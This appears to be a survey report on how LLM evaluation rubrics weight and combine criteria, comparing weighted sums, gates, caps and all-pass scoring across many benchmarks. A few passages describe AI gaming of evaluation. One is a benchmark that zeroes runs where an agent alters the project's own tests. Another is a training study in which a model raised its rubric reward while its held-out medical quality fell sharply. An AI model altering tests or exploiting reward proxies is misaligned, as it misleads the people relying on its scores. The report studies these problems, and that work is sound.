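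The choice of grader affected accuracy much more than the weights did. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 0.589 when GPT-4.1-mini gave the verdicts and 0.802 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Better weights added at most three percentage points there with any of the five graders. On a limited budget, it makes sense to improve the verdicts first, especially as the comparisons used to set the weights take many requests: 110 per round for a rubric with 11 criteria and 2,256 for one with 48. But the method sets the weights only once per question, no matter how many responses it scores.

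Weights had a larger effect when Yang and colleagues used the scores to train three small Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made it more likely to produce responses like the high-scoring ones. The researchers tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer, with a correction for length.

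| Model | Before training | Trained with equal weights | Trained with pairwise weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

The smallest model improved nearly three times as much with GPT-4.1's weights as with equal weights. A small bias in the scores probably matters more when they are used for training, because training applies the bias thousands of times and the model learns whatever the biased scores reward. Part of the advantage may also come from GPT-4.1 favoring the same qualities when it chose the weights and when it judged the final answers.

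### When criteria overlap

Yang and colleagues' other example compares two responses about longer opening hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but recommends a course of action, which three overlapping criteria each reward. If the rubric also has one criterion for benefits and one for drawbacks, the better response meets two criteria and the worse one meets three.

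Equal weights are therefore not neutral, because overlapping criteria multiply the weight of whatever they reward, whether or not anyone intended this.

Comparing weighted and unweighted totals would not reveal that a rubric counts the same feature three times, because both totals include the repetition. Overlapping criteria tend to get the same verdicts, and correlated verdicts bring the two totals closer together, so both can rank responses almost identically.

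Much of the benefit from better weights may come from correcting for overlap between criteria. The overlap discount doesn't consider importance, but it achieved nearly two thirds of the average gain from pairwise comparisons. The pairwise method also corrects for overlap, since its prompt includes an instruction to treat a duplicate or vague umbrella criterion as less important than a specific one.

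Discounting by correlation also carries a risk, because two criteria can get similar verdicts without measuring the same thing. For example, a knowledgeable model might name the right drug and give the right dose, while a weak one does neither. The verdicts on these criteria would correlate strongly, so a discount would reduce the credit for each, even though a patient needs both facts.

Designers can also prevent double counting when they write the rubric. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, requires criteria that don't overlap and that together cover the whole correct answer. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, groups its 129 criteria into categories with fixed shares of the score. As in PaperBench's tree, splitting a category into more checks doesn't raise its share, but fixed shares don't prevent double counting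 when criteria in different categories overlap.

### An experiment that found almost no effect

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, reached a less favorable conclusion about weighting. Like Yang and colleagues, they held the criteria and verdicts fixed, and they compared four ways of combining them. The simplest weighted each criterion in proportion to its importance, which a model rated from 1 to 5. The other three arranged the criteria in a tree, applied the overlap discount, or did both.

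| Method | Accuracy with DeepSeek as grader | Accuracy with Llama as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list with importance ratings | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Flat list with overlap discount | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Tree | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Tree with overlap discount | 72.53% | 71.33% |

Accuracy changes by between −1.67 and +0.27 percentage points compared with the flat list. These percentages are consistent with a test on 750 pairs, the number Qian and colleagues used for preference data elsewhere in the paper. On that many pairs, the best result would mean two more correct and the worst twelve or thirteen fewer. They conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how the scores are combined.

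In the experiment, replacing one reasonable weighting with another gained almost nothing. This doesn't show that weights are useless, because the flat list already uses importance ratings and no condition uses equal weights.

Yang and colleagues' results agree with this where the two studies can be compared. Both used RubricBench, where the overlap discount and directly assigned weights scored practically the same, 0.780 and 0.778. The improvement to 0.795 came from pairwise comparisons, which Qian and colleagues didn't test.

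The design of the rubrics also limited how much weights could help. According to *RubricBench* (2026), each of its rubrics has 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria, which are meant to be essential conditions, not an exhaustive checklist. If the experts followed these instructions, there are few trivial criteria that could outweigh the important ones. Ratings from 1 to 5 also cannot differ very much from equal weights. If a rubric used each rating equally often and its criteria were uncorrelated, the correlation between its weighted and unweighted totals would be 0.90. If it used only 4s and 5s, the correlation would be 0.99.

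The studies suggest that weights help when a rubric mixes essential criteria with minor or overlapping ones and the weights reliably reflect the difference. Weights set by a benchmark's designers don't always help. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), they lowered accuracy compared with equal weights in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. Aich and colleagues propose a test for a separate question, whether experts' weights match a wider panel's view of importance.

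### From pairs of responses to rankings of models

These experiments each compare two responses to one question, but a leaderboard ranks models by their average scores over hundreds or thousands of questions, so many of the reversals between individual responses cancel out.

If a response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion in the four-criterion rubric, the difference between its weighted score and its unweighted pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.15. Averaging over 5,000 conversations reduces that standard deviation to about 0.002, but it does not remove any difference caused by a model systematically doing better on heavily weighted criteria.

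If p_k is the share of conversations in which a model meets criterion k, and every conversation uses the same weights, then

weighted score − unweighted pass rate = covariance(w, p) / mean(w)

The covariance is taken across criteria and is zero if a model does equally well on heavy and light ones. Weighting reverses the order of two models only if they differ more in this term than in their pass rates.

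For example, Model X meets each of the four criteria in 60% of conversations, so it scores 0.60 with or without weights. Model Y meets the 10-point criterion in 70% of conversations, the 5-point criterion in 60%, the 3-point criterion in 52% and the 2-point criterion in 50%. Its unweighted pass rate is 0.58, but its weighted score is 0.628. Y ranks above X when weights are used because it more often meets the criterion the expert considers most important. Adding more conversations would not change this difference between the two rankings.

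HealthBench's rubrics differ between conversations, so its formula is more complicated. As Shi and colleagues describe, the benchmark gives every conversation equal weight, so the points only affect how much each criterion counts relative to others in the same conversation. A conversation about an emergency counts no more than one about a mild cold, regardless of the points in their rubrics.

No one appears to have published a rank correlation between models' weighted and unweighted scores on HealthBench, or on any other benchmark with point-weighted, met/not-met criteria. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks that combine graded scores.

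*ReFigBench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. It scores each slide on five qualities and recalculates the ranking of ten system configurations under twelve sets of weights. The rank correlation with the original order was never below 0.95. With equal weights it was 0.976, which for ten systems without ties means that two pairs of neighbors swapped places.

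*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) measures how far language models change their style when a prompt calls for it, using a score with three parts. Weighting the parts equally reversed the order of only one pair among the eight models, a rank correlation of 0.929 (Kendall's tau). The same four models ranked highest under every combined score tested, but the order of the top three, whose margins of error overlapped heavily, depended on the weights.

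In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), a study of Korean essays, students had the lowest average score under the original weights and all four alternatives. Two language models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swapped places when content, organization and expression each counted for a third of the score instead of 40%, 10% and 50%. Weighting all 16 criteria equally raised the averages by 2 to 5 points. Weights can therefore change scores noticeably while barely changing the ranking, so scores calculated with different weights are not comparable.

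In all three studies, changing the weights mostly reordered systems with similar scores and left the broad ranking intact. HealthBench may behave the same way, but the studies are weak evidence for this because they used graded scores on three or five broad qualities, while HealthBench uses thousands of separate rubrics with penalties. Anyone with the saved verdicts from a HealthBench run could check by recomputing the scores with different weights. This would require no new grading, because the weights are applied only after the grader has finished.

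## Do point weights reflect what matters most?

Weights improve a ranking only if the heavily weighted criteria are the important ones. Aich and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI give an example where they are not, a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project for external review. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct filename, 5 for reporting a particular error figure, 5 for clear headings and 1 for correctly recommending against the freeze for now. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16, or 94%. In a better version, the recommendation is worth 5 points, the error figure 3 and the filename 1, so a memo with the same mistake scores at most 4 out of 9, or 44%.

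### How designers choose the numbers

The simplest way to set weights is to let an expert pick any number on a scale, as HealthBench's physicians did between −10 and +10. But an expert can give almost every criterion 10 points, in which case the weights hardly differ. *NPCBench* (2026), which tests models on a cancer of the upper throat, instead makes the positive criteria for each question total 10 points, so clinicians can give one criterion more only by giving others less. Each major error subtracts 2 points and each minor error subtracts 1.

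Other designers have experts choose a level of importance first. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had experts pick one of six levels and then a weight within that level's range, to make the weights less noisy. *MoReBench* (2025), on moral reasoning, and *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), on military planning, give each level a single weight.

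| Level | PRBench | MA-Bench | MoReBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | 8 to 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Important | 4 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Slightly important | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | not used | −1 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | −5 | −2 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | −9 | −3 |

MoReBench, MA-Bench and PRBench use matching importance labels but assign them different relative weights. A critically important criterion is worth three slightly important ones in MoReBench and four and a half in MA-Bench. In PRBench the ratio can be anything from 2.7 to 10. The score depends on this ratio, but an expert may be sure that one criterion is critical and another minor without having an opinion on whether the ratio should be 3 or 10.

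A criterion's label can also conflict with its weight. In LIFESEARCH, the benchmark of web research tasks, Wang and colleagues label each criterion as a must-have or a nice-to-have, but the label doesn't affect the score, which uses a separate weight between 0 and 1. The format therefore allows a nice-to-have to outweigh a must-have.

Models can set weights too. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) divides 100 points among the criteria of a financial task in steps of 0.1. The expert rubrics it competes with are much coarser. One benchmark uses whole points, and two give every criterion one point. The extra precision may add little. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the numbers that GPT-4.1 assigned directly were barely better than equal weights. With the same model, two existing methods that use coarse importance levels and one that averages repeated sets of numbers each improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage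 points. GPT-4.1 can apparently judge roughly which criteria matter, but its exact numbers are noisy. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare, a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance at all.

### Levels and category shares in MBABench-2.0

Designers can also set how much each part of the assessment counts. *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, bases 80% of the score on an expert rubric, 10% on citation accuracy, and 10% on source quality.

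MBABench-2.0, the benchmark of financial spreadsheets, combines fixed shares with importance levels. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, explain the calculation. Finance experts sorted 129 criteria into 12 categories and gave each criterion one of four levels: ultra important (12 base points), highly important (5), important (2) or not absolutely crucial (1). They also gave each category a fixed share of the score. The weight of criterion i is

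w_i = (b_i × d_i) / (sum of b_j × d_j in its category) × W_c

Here b is the base points, W_c is the category's share, and d is a discount that equals 1 for most criteria. The sum covers only the criteria that apply to the task, so if one doesn't apply, its weight goes to the others in its category.

Getting the final calculations right counts for 10.36% of the score, because that criterion has 12 of the 22 base points in a category worth 19%. That is about 130 times as much as using the correct file extension, which counts for 0.08%, although base points differ by at most 12 to 1. Most of the difference comes from the categories' weights and how many criteria share them. Three accuracy criteria share 19% of the score, an average of 6.3% each, while 36 formatting criteria share 9.5%, an average of 0.26%.

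The discount cuts nine criteria to 35% of their base points. An agent can largely meet these by keeping what the starting workbook already contains, so Poeltl and colleagues expect them to reveal little about its skill. One of the nine requires all assumptions to be in one place and counts for 1.03% of the score. Another criterion in the same category, which requires a single date to drive the whole timeline, has no discount and counts for 2.94%. The experts called both highly important.

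The discount can reverse the experts' ranking of criteria. In that category, a discounted "important" criterion counts for 0.41%, less than the 0.59% for one that the experts called not absolutely crucial. The discount makes sense for telling strong agents from weak ones, but less sense for judging whether a spreadsheet is fit for use, because a missing feature is equally inconvenient whether it was easy or hard to include.

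### A test of 60 expert-written rubrics

Aich and colleagues examined 60 human-written rubrics to test whether the experts' point weights reflect how much each criterion matters. Half came from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks.

They measured importance with the content validity ratio (CVR), which Lawshe introduced in 1975 for checking the items in a test. Each member of a panel votes on whether a criterion is essential. If n of N members vote yes,

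CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The CVR is 1 if everyone votes yes, 0 if half do and −1 if nobody does. For each rubric, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the criteria's CVRs and the sizes of their weights, ignoring minus signs. A correlation of 1 means the weights put the criteria in the same order as the votes, and −1 means the opposite order.

According to the paper's methods section, the "expert panel" mentioned in its abstract consisted of personas generated by a language model, GPT-5.5, not people. For each task, the model wrote five one-line expert profiles from the instructions alone, then voted in each role. For a review of ambulance crews' cardiac care, the personas included a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist and two kinds of auditor.

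The insulin rubric from the start of this report shows how the calculation works, with invented votes.

| Criterion | Point weight | Votes for "essential" | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Gives instructions for monitoring safety | +7 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Explains why a doctor would prescribe insulin | +5 | 1 | −0.6 |
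| Refers her to a professional for dosing | +4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Explains things in overly complex terms | −2 | 0 | −1.0 |

The two orders differ only in the place of the referral, and the rank correlation is 0.83.

The real rubrics did much worse, with a mean correlation of 0.195. Ignoring ties, this means the heavier of two criteria also had more votes in roughly 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The average covers 48 rubrics because every criterion in the other 12 got the same number of votes, leaving no order to compare. Ten of the 48 had a negative correlation, meaning they tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential.

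Chance may explain why those ten rubrics had negative correlations. The rubrics had about 15 criteria on average, judging by how many the researchers added when they duplicated half of them. With so few criteria, chance alone would make the correlation vary by about 0.27 from one rubric to the next. Even if every expert followed the panel's order equally weakly, about 11 of 48 rubrics would have a negative correlation. The weak average correlation is therefore more informative than the number of negative ones.

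The result is also limited because one model plays all five personas. They share its knowledge and blind spots, so a unanimous vote is not five independent opinions. Where the panel and the rubric's author disagree, the author may be right. Aich and colleagues repeated part of their study with Claude and Gemini models, but they checked how damaging the wording of criteria changes the votes, not how the votes relate to weights. Only a panel of human experts could settle whether the weights are wrong.

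A separate experiment shows that bad weights are easy to miss. The researchers took 35 rubrics and moved points from criteria that the panel considered essential to the other criteria, leaving the wording unchanged. The smallest shift lowered the mean correlation from 0.19 to −0.52, but 16 of their 17 other measures of rubric quality did not change because they don't use the weights. A reviewer who reads every criterion carefully but ignores the weights would also miss the problem.

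### What a response keeps after failing a core criterion

Aich and colleagues call a criterion core if its CVR is above zero, which takes at least three of five votes. Their "failure score retention" is the most a response can keep after failing one core criterion and satisfying everything else:

retention = 1 − (smallest core weight) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

In the insulin rubric, the weights add up to 32. The core criteria are made-up information (8 points), safety monitoring (7) and the referral (4). A response that fails only the referral, the core criterion with the lowest weight, loses 4 of the 32 points, so retention is 1 − 4/32, or 0.875. HealthBench's formula leaves penalties out of the denominator, so the same response would score 18/22, or 0.82.

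Mean retention over the 60 rubrics was 0.950, so a response can typically fail something the panel considers essential and lose only 5% of the score. Much of this high retention comes from the length of the rubrics. With 15 equal weights, failing any one criterion leaves 14/15 of the score, or 0.93, so even a rubric with no misplaced points would have high retention. Reweighting therefore has a limited effect, and a designer who wants one failure to determine the result needs a gate.

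The experts' weights only loosely followed the panel's ranking of the criteria, but the experts gave few points to criteria the panel considered dispensable. Core criteria held 83.5% of the points on average.

### Importance, harm and difficulty

The weights and the votes may also disagree because they measure different things. The personas voted on whether a criterion was essential to the task, while an expert might assign points by how much harm a failure could do. For example, an answer about the capital of France is useless without the word "Paris", but leaving it out harms nobody. A warning about a rare drug interaction is irrelevant to most readers, but it could save the life of someone who takes both drugs.

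*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, weights criteria by harm. One safety criterion adds 6 points if the response passes and subtracts 5 if it fails, a difference of 11, while failing a formatting criterion subtracts only 1. *MoReBench* uses weights to reflect both how necessary a criterion is and how harmful an error is. Its instructions reserve +3 for a criterion without which the response is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and −3 for an error that can make it "actively harmful". Adding these points together treats the worst omission and the worst harm as equally bad.

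Difficulty is a third possible meaning of a weight. Starace and colleagues note that a weight in PaperBench stands for an item's importance, not necessarily for how hard it is to implement. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues label each of their 1,257 military planning criteria by importance and by the type of reasoning required. Models met 58.1% of the positive criteria when a single document stated the answer, but only 33.4% when they had to infer it. They also met 56.9% of the critically important criteria but only 37.5% of those one level below, labeled important. Weighting these criteria by difficulty would therefore shift points away from what planners consider critical.

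Giving difficult criteria more weight can make sense, because they are more useful for comparing strong models. But someone choosing a model for use with patients needs to know how often it gets the vital points right, including the easy ones.

### Supervisors' weights against a system's defaults

In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) asked 84 thesis supervisors, mostly in Germany, to weight the 35 criteria of RubiSCoT, an AI system that grades theses. The supervisors divided 100% among the criteria for each of five chapters, so they couldn't give every criterion a high weight.

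The supervisors' average weights differed from the system's defaults by a mean of 4.3 percentage points. That is a large difference, since each chapter has about seven criteria and the average weight is only about 14%. The gap was largest for the introduction, at 6.9 points, and smallest for the research design, at 1.7. In the introduction, the default weight for positioning the thesis within its academic field was 16 points higher than the supervisors' average. Supervisors cared more about how the student framed the problem and whether the sources were relevant.

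The researchers then regraded 80 theses with the supervisors' weights and compared the chapter scores with human examiners' scores. With the default weights, the system's scores differed from the examiners' by 11.18% on average. One set of weights for all theses reduced this to 11.16%. The best of four versions, which used separate weights for four types of degree, reduced it to 10.85%, an improvement that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). On the 70 theses with two examiners, the examiners' scores differed from each other by only 4.44%.

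Large changes in weights can have little effect if the criterion scores are similar. Suppose a thesis earns 80 on every criterion in a chapter except one, where it earns 70. Moving 16 percentage points of weight from that criterion to the others raises the chapter score by only 1.6 points. Gursahaney and colleagues suspect that the system and the examiners differ mainly in how they interpret the criteria and judge the evidence, which no choice of weights can fix. The survey recorded what supervisors say they value, which may differ from what they reward when grading. The people who answered it were also not necessarily those who graded the theses.

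### Whether experts would choose the same weights

Averaging the weights chosen by 84 supervisors can hide strong disagreement among them. Gursahaney and colleagues calculated how much the supervisors' weights varied for each criterion, but the paper reports only how far the average weights were from the defaults. The individual answers are in a public dataset. The 4.44% figure measures how closely examiners agreed on scores, not weights.

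PRBench has a similar gap because independent experts reviewed its criteria but not their points. They accepted 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. Akyürek and colleagues found that legal experts used both ends of the point scale more often than financial experts. Legal questions may involve more critical issues, or legal experts may be more willing to call something critical. The data cannot separate these explanations because the two groups weighted different criteria.

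As Borgohain and Mariathas point out, HealthBench's physician verdicts only label criteria as met or not met, so they don't show whether a second physician would have assigned the same points. Testing this would take far less work than collecting the verdicts did. Several physicians could each divide 100 points among the criteria for the same few hundred conversations, and OpenAI could recalculate scores from its saved verdicts using each physician's weights to see how much the results change.

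## Should strength elsewhere make up for a failed essential criterion?

Better weights can increase the penalty for failing an essential criterion, but a weighted sum is compensatory, meaning a response can still make up the lost points on other criteria. Conjunctive scoring requires a response to meet every essential criterion, however well it does on the others. Qian and colleagues found little difference between ways of combining verdicts, but they compared only weighted averages, which are all compensatory.

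Designers have four main alternatives. Let s be the weighted score, c a cap, h the number of the N criteria that the response meets, and k a minimum for h.

- All-pass score = 1 if the response satisfies every essential criterion, otherwise 0
- Gated score = s if it satisfies every essential criterion, otherwise 0
- Capped score = s if it satisfies every essential criterion, otherwise the smaller of s and c
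- Threshold score = max(0, h − k + 1) / (N − k + 1)

The earlier example rubric had positive criteria worth 10, 5, 3 and 2 points and a penalty of 8. Suppose the expert considers both meeting the 10-point criterion and avoiding the penalty essential. The cap is 0.40, and the threshold is three of the five criteria.

| Response | Weighted | All-pass | Gated | Capped | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
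| A: meets the 10- and 5-point criteria | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| B: misses only the 10-point criterion | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C: meets everything but has the serious fault | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The threshold puts Response A last, although A is the only response that meets every essential criterion. The threshold only requires a response to meet enough criteria, whether or not they are essential.

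### Zero for a single failure

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognize what kind of problem a professional situation poses. Its 223 tasks cover areas such as acquisitions, contract negotiations and clinical pharmacy. Each has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". A response that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise

score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

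where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria met. A response that meets all the mandatory criteria, four of the good-to-have and three of the ideal scores 0.40 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.83. One that fails a single mandatory criterion and meets the other 14 scores 0. If the 0.40 were simply divided among the mandatory criteria, it would score 0.92.

Maloo defends this with a task in which the model has to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer. Three colleagues have quit over his behavior, he once sued a former employer for wrongful termination, and he alone maintains three critical systems. The plan could end up as evidence in court. If one goal depends on other people, such as taking part in code reviews, the engineer can argue that colleagues refused to cooperate. His lawyer needs only one such argument, so four sound goals don't make up for the flawed one.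 Every frontier model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models, passed the essential-criteria gate on 27.9% of tasks. It averaged 82.6% on those tasks and 22.6% overall. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria, and a weighted sum would have given it credit for them.

Among the top 12 models, pass rates ran from 10.8% to 27.9%, while average scores on passed tasks were between 71.7% and 84.1%. Maloo concludes that the gate isolates a separate skill, recognizing the problem, and that models do the work about equally well once they recognize it. Part of the similarity comes from the formula, because every passing response starts at 0.40, which shrinks differences on the remaining criteria to 60% of their size. Each model's average also covers only the tasks it passed. Maloo had no human experts attempt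 the tasks, so it is unclear how often a competent professional would pass the gate.

A gate doesn't have to award points for passing it. In *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage professional projects, fatal gates have a weight of zero and the grader checks them separately. In a manufacturing task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If a simulation shows the tool colliding with or gouging the part, the agent scores zero, however close the final shape is to the reference. Giving this gate zero weight makes sense, since an agent that does nothing also avoids a collision.

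### Caps for serious but partial failures

A designer may want failing an essential criterion to count heavily without erasing the credit earned elsewhere. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 changes to real software projects, uses both gates and caps. A run scores zero if it fails a gate, for example by altering the project's own tests. If it fails a "blocker", a criterion the task's author marked as must-pass, its score is capped, for example at 0.60.

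With that cap, a change that earned 0.85 on the weighted criteria drops to 0.60, while one that earned 0.45 keeps its score. The cap therefore preserves differences among weak attempts but removes them among strong ones, because 0.65 and 0.95 both become 0.60.

Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models on the tasks, five times each. "Full credit" is the share of runs that scored 1.0, and the last column shows how many points the model lost to caps and gates.

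| Model | Full credit | Score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.4% | 63.7% | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.6% | 46.5% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.0% | 33.5% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.0% | 32.5% | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.0% | 32.2% | 2.9 |

All-pass scoring would put the bottom four models between 1.0% and 3.8%. With partial credit, they score between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini is clearly ahead of the other three, which remain statistically indistinguishable from one another.

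Caps and gates affected about one run in ten and didn't change the ranking. They reduced the two leaders' scores more than most other models', because a cap lowers a score only when the rest of the work is good. The Gemini and Qwen runs that failed a gate would have scored about zero anyway. But these rules can still decide the result on a particular task. On one about canceling queued jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek averaged 75.6%.

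### A minimum number of criteria

ClinConsensus, the Chinese medical benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, gives a response no credit unless it meets at least ten. A response that meets ten scores 1/21, or 4.8%, and one that meets 15 scores 6/21, or 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues call this rule "conjunctive in spirit" and contrast it with HealthBench, which they call compensatory because it has no minimum coverage.

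Zheng and colleagues based the threshold of ten criteria on answers that physicians wrote for 285 cases. Other physicians graded these answers and found that they met 10.19 criteria on average. The median was nine, so at least half of the answers would have scored zero. The threshold is a reference point for comparing models, and Zheng and colleagues say that it is not a clinical safety standard.

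The 11 models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their threshold scores ran from 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this gap of about 20 points comes from the formula, which subtracts nine from the number of criteria each response met and divides by 21. Zheng and colleagues instead take the gap as a sign that many responses collect scattered points without reaching the threshold. GPT-5.2 met 15.63 criteria on average, so it would have scored 6.63/21, or 31.6%, even if all its responses had cleared the threshold. Its actual score, 32.9%, is slightly higher because responses that met fewer than nine criteria score zero instead of a negative number.

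The threshold also left the models in the same order as plain averaging, but it adds information about individual cases. In 160 of the 2,500 cases, no model met ten criteria. In one of these, a patient on cancer immunotherapy had suspected lung inflammation, and all 11 models left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps. About 9% of all responses (2,608) met eight or nine criteria and scored nothing. These responses lost little, though, because meeting the tenth criterion is worth only 4.8 points, compared with at least 40 for the last mandatory criterion in KWBench.

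In about half of the cases, a response could reach the threshold of ten by meeting generic criteria alone, such as those on politeness and disclaimers, but only about 1% of the responses that cleared it did so without any case-specific content. More seriously, a response can miss the one sign of an emergency, meet 20 other criteria and still score 52%.

### When every criterion has to be met

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) applies all-pass scoring to 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. A grader marks each criterion true or false, and a run passes only if it meets every criterion. The researchers justify this by saying that they included only must-haves, so a run that misses one has not completed the task. Each agent attempts every task eight times, and its leaderboard score, Pass@1, is the average share of runs that pass.

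If a response meets each of n criteria independently with probability p, it meets all of them with probability

p × p × ... × p = pⁿ

*Degradation Analysis of Probabilistic Parallel Choice Systems* (2014) uses the same multiplication for machines that fail when any one part fails, and notes that such a machine is less reliable than its weakest part. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) applies it to chains of reasoning steps. With ten criteria, each met with probability 0.9, the all-pass rate is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. With 30 such criteria it is 0.04, so the all-pass rate depends heavily on how finely the expert divided the task.

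Because of the exponent, all-pass scoring also shrinks the differences between weak models and widens those between strong ones. With ten criteria, models that meet 40% and 60% of them have all-pass rates of 0.0001 and 0.006, which are too close for a benchmark of ordinary size to tell apart. Models that meet 90% and 95% have rates of 0.35 and 0.60.

Real criteria are seldom independent. Suppose a model meets every criterion on the easy half of the questions and meets each criterion with probability 0.8 on the other half. It still meets 90% overall, but its all-pass rate is (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2, or 0.55. If the criteria always succeeded or failed together, the rate would be 0.9, the highest possible. Dependence can also lower the all-pass rate. If every response missed exactly one of the ten criteria, and which one varied between responses, the model would again meet 90% of them, but its all-pass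 rate would be zero.

APEX-Agents shows strong positive dependence between criteria. Its best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of criteria on average and passed 24.0% of runs. The rubrics are short, which makes passing easier: they average four criteria, and 92 tasks have only one. But even with rubrics this short, the pass rate would be at most 13% if each criterion were met independently 39.5% of the time. Of the agent's runs, 24.0% met every criterion, 40.3% met none, and 32.6% met some but not all, averaging a little under half. The rest timed out. The eight agents rank in the same order by average share of criteria met and by Pass@1, apart from a tie on Pass@1.

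Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, found a similar pattern with agents that operate 26 simulated iPhone apps belonging to a fictional user. Each of the 133 tasks has between four and 13 criteria, 8.4 on average, and the grader also gives a separate pass or fail for the whole run. When agents had both a text description and an image of the screen, average rubric scores ranged from 29% for Qwen3.5, which passed 10.5% of tasks, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 51.9%. The share of runs that met every criterion was within 2.3 percentage points of the pass rate. If agents met each criterion independently at their average rate, Opus would have met all of them in about 17% of runs and Qwen in fewer than 1%.

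One run shows the difference between the two scores. Opus was asked to work out the user's commuting pattern. It looked through the ride app, the emailed receipts and the bank transactions, but ran out of its 50 steps before it had finished entering the figures in a spreadsheet. It earned 0.45, even though the user couldn't use the spreadsheet. Among the failed runs of the five strongest models, 23% ended early with a rubric score of at least 0.67.

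### Partial credit for unusable work

A banking task in *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) shows why a designer might refuse partial credit altogether. Agents had to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 attempts, they valued the assets correctly and paid out exactly $40,000, but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. A weighted sum would give points for the valuation and the correct total. *Bank-World* instead sets the score to zero when an attempt fails a mandatory requirement, because two partners are still underpaid even though the total is correct.

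Rupawalla gives partial credit to attempts that pass the mandatory requirements, and also reports how often attempts earned full marks. On the 25 tasks with a single instruction, the two measures rank the models differently. Gemini 4 Argon had a higher mean score than Claude Opus 5.5, 0.513 to 0.438, but Opus earned full marks more often, in 42.0% of attempts to Gemini's 38.5%. Gemini had 28 attempts with partial credit, averaging about 0.91, and Opus had only four. A bank whose staff check and finish the agent's work might prefer Gemini, while one that wants finished work might prefer Opus. With only 25 tasks, neither lead is statistically reliable.

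Compensation becomes more harmful when developers train a model on the score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of medical criteria as the reward. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which the training had not used, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers point out that a reminder to drink water can earn the same reward as a correct decision about urgency, though it is far easier to produce.

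Their remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. The basic formula is

score = (sum of W_g × S_g) / (sum of W_g)

W_g is the total size of the weights in group g, and S_g is 1 if the response satisfies every criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. The final version also gives each group a failure clause, which voids the group if, for instance, the response delays urgent care. Training with this version raised the HealthBench score to 35.0 and left the consensus score at 36.8. Both scores are better than with the weighted sum, but the consensus score is still well below the untrained model's 54.1. A model can still make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

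Requiring every criterion would close that loophole, but a weak model trained on the all-pass score would learn very little. If it independently meets each of ten criteria half the time, raising its rate on one of them to 60% increases the average score by 0.01 but the all-pass rate by only 0.0002. Vidgen and colleagues use all-pass scores for their leaderboard but suggest the share of criteria met for training, because it rewards partial progress.

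### When one verdict decides the result

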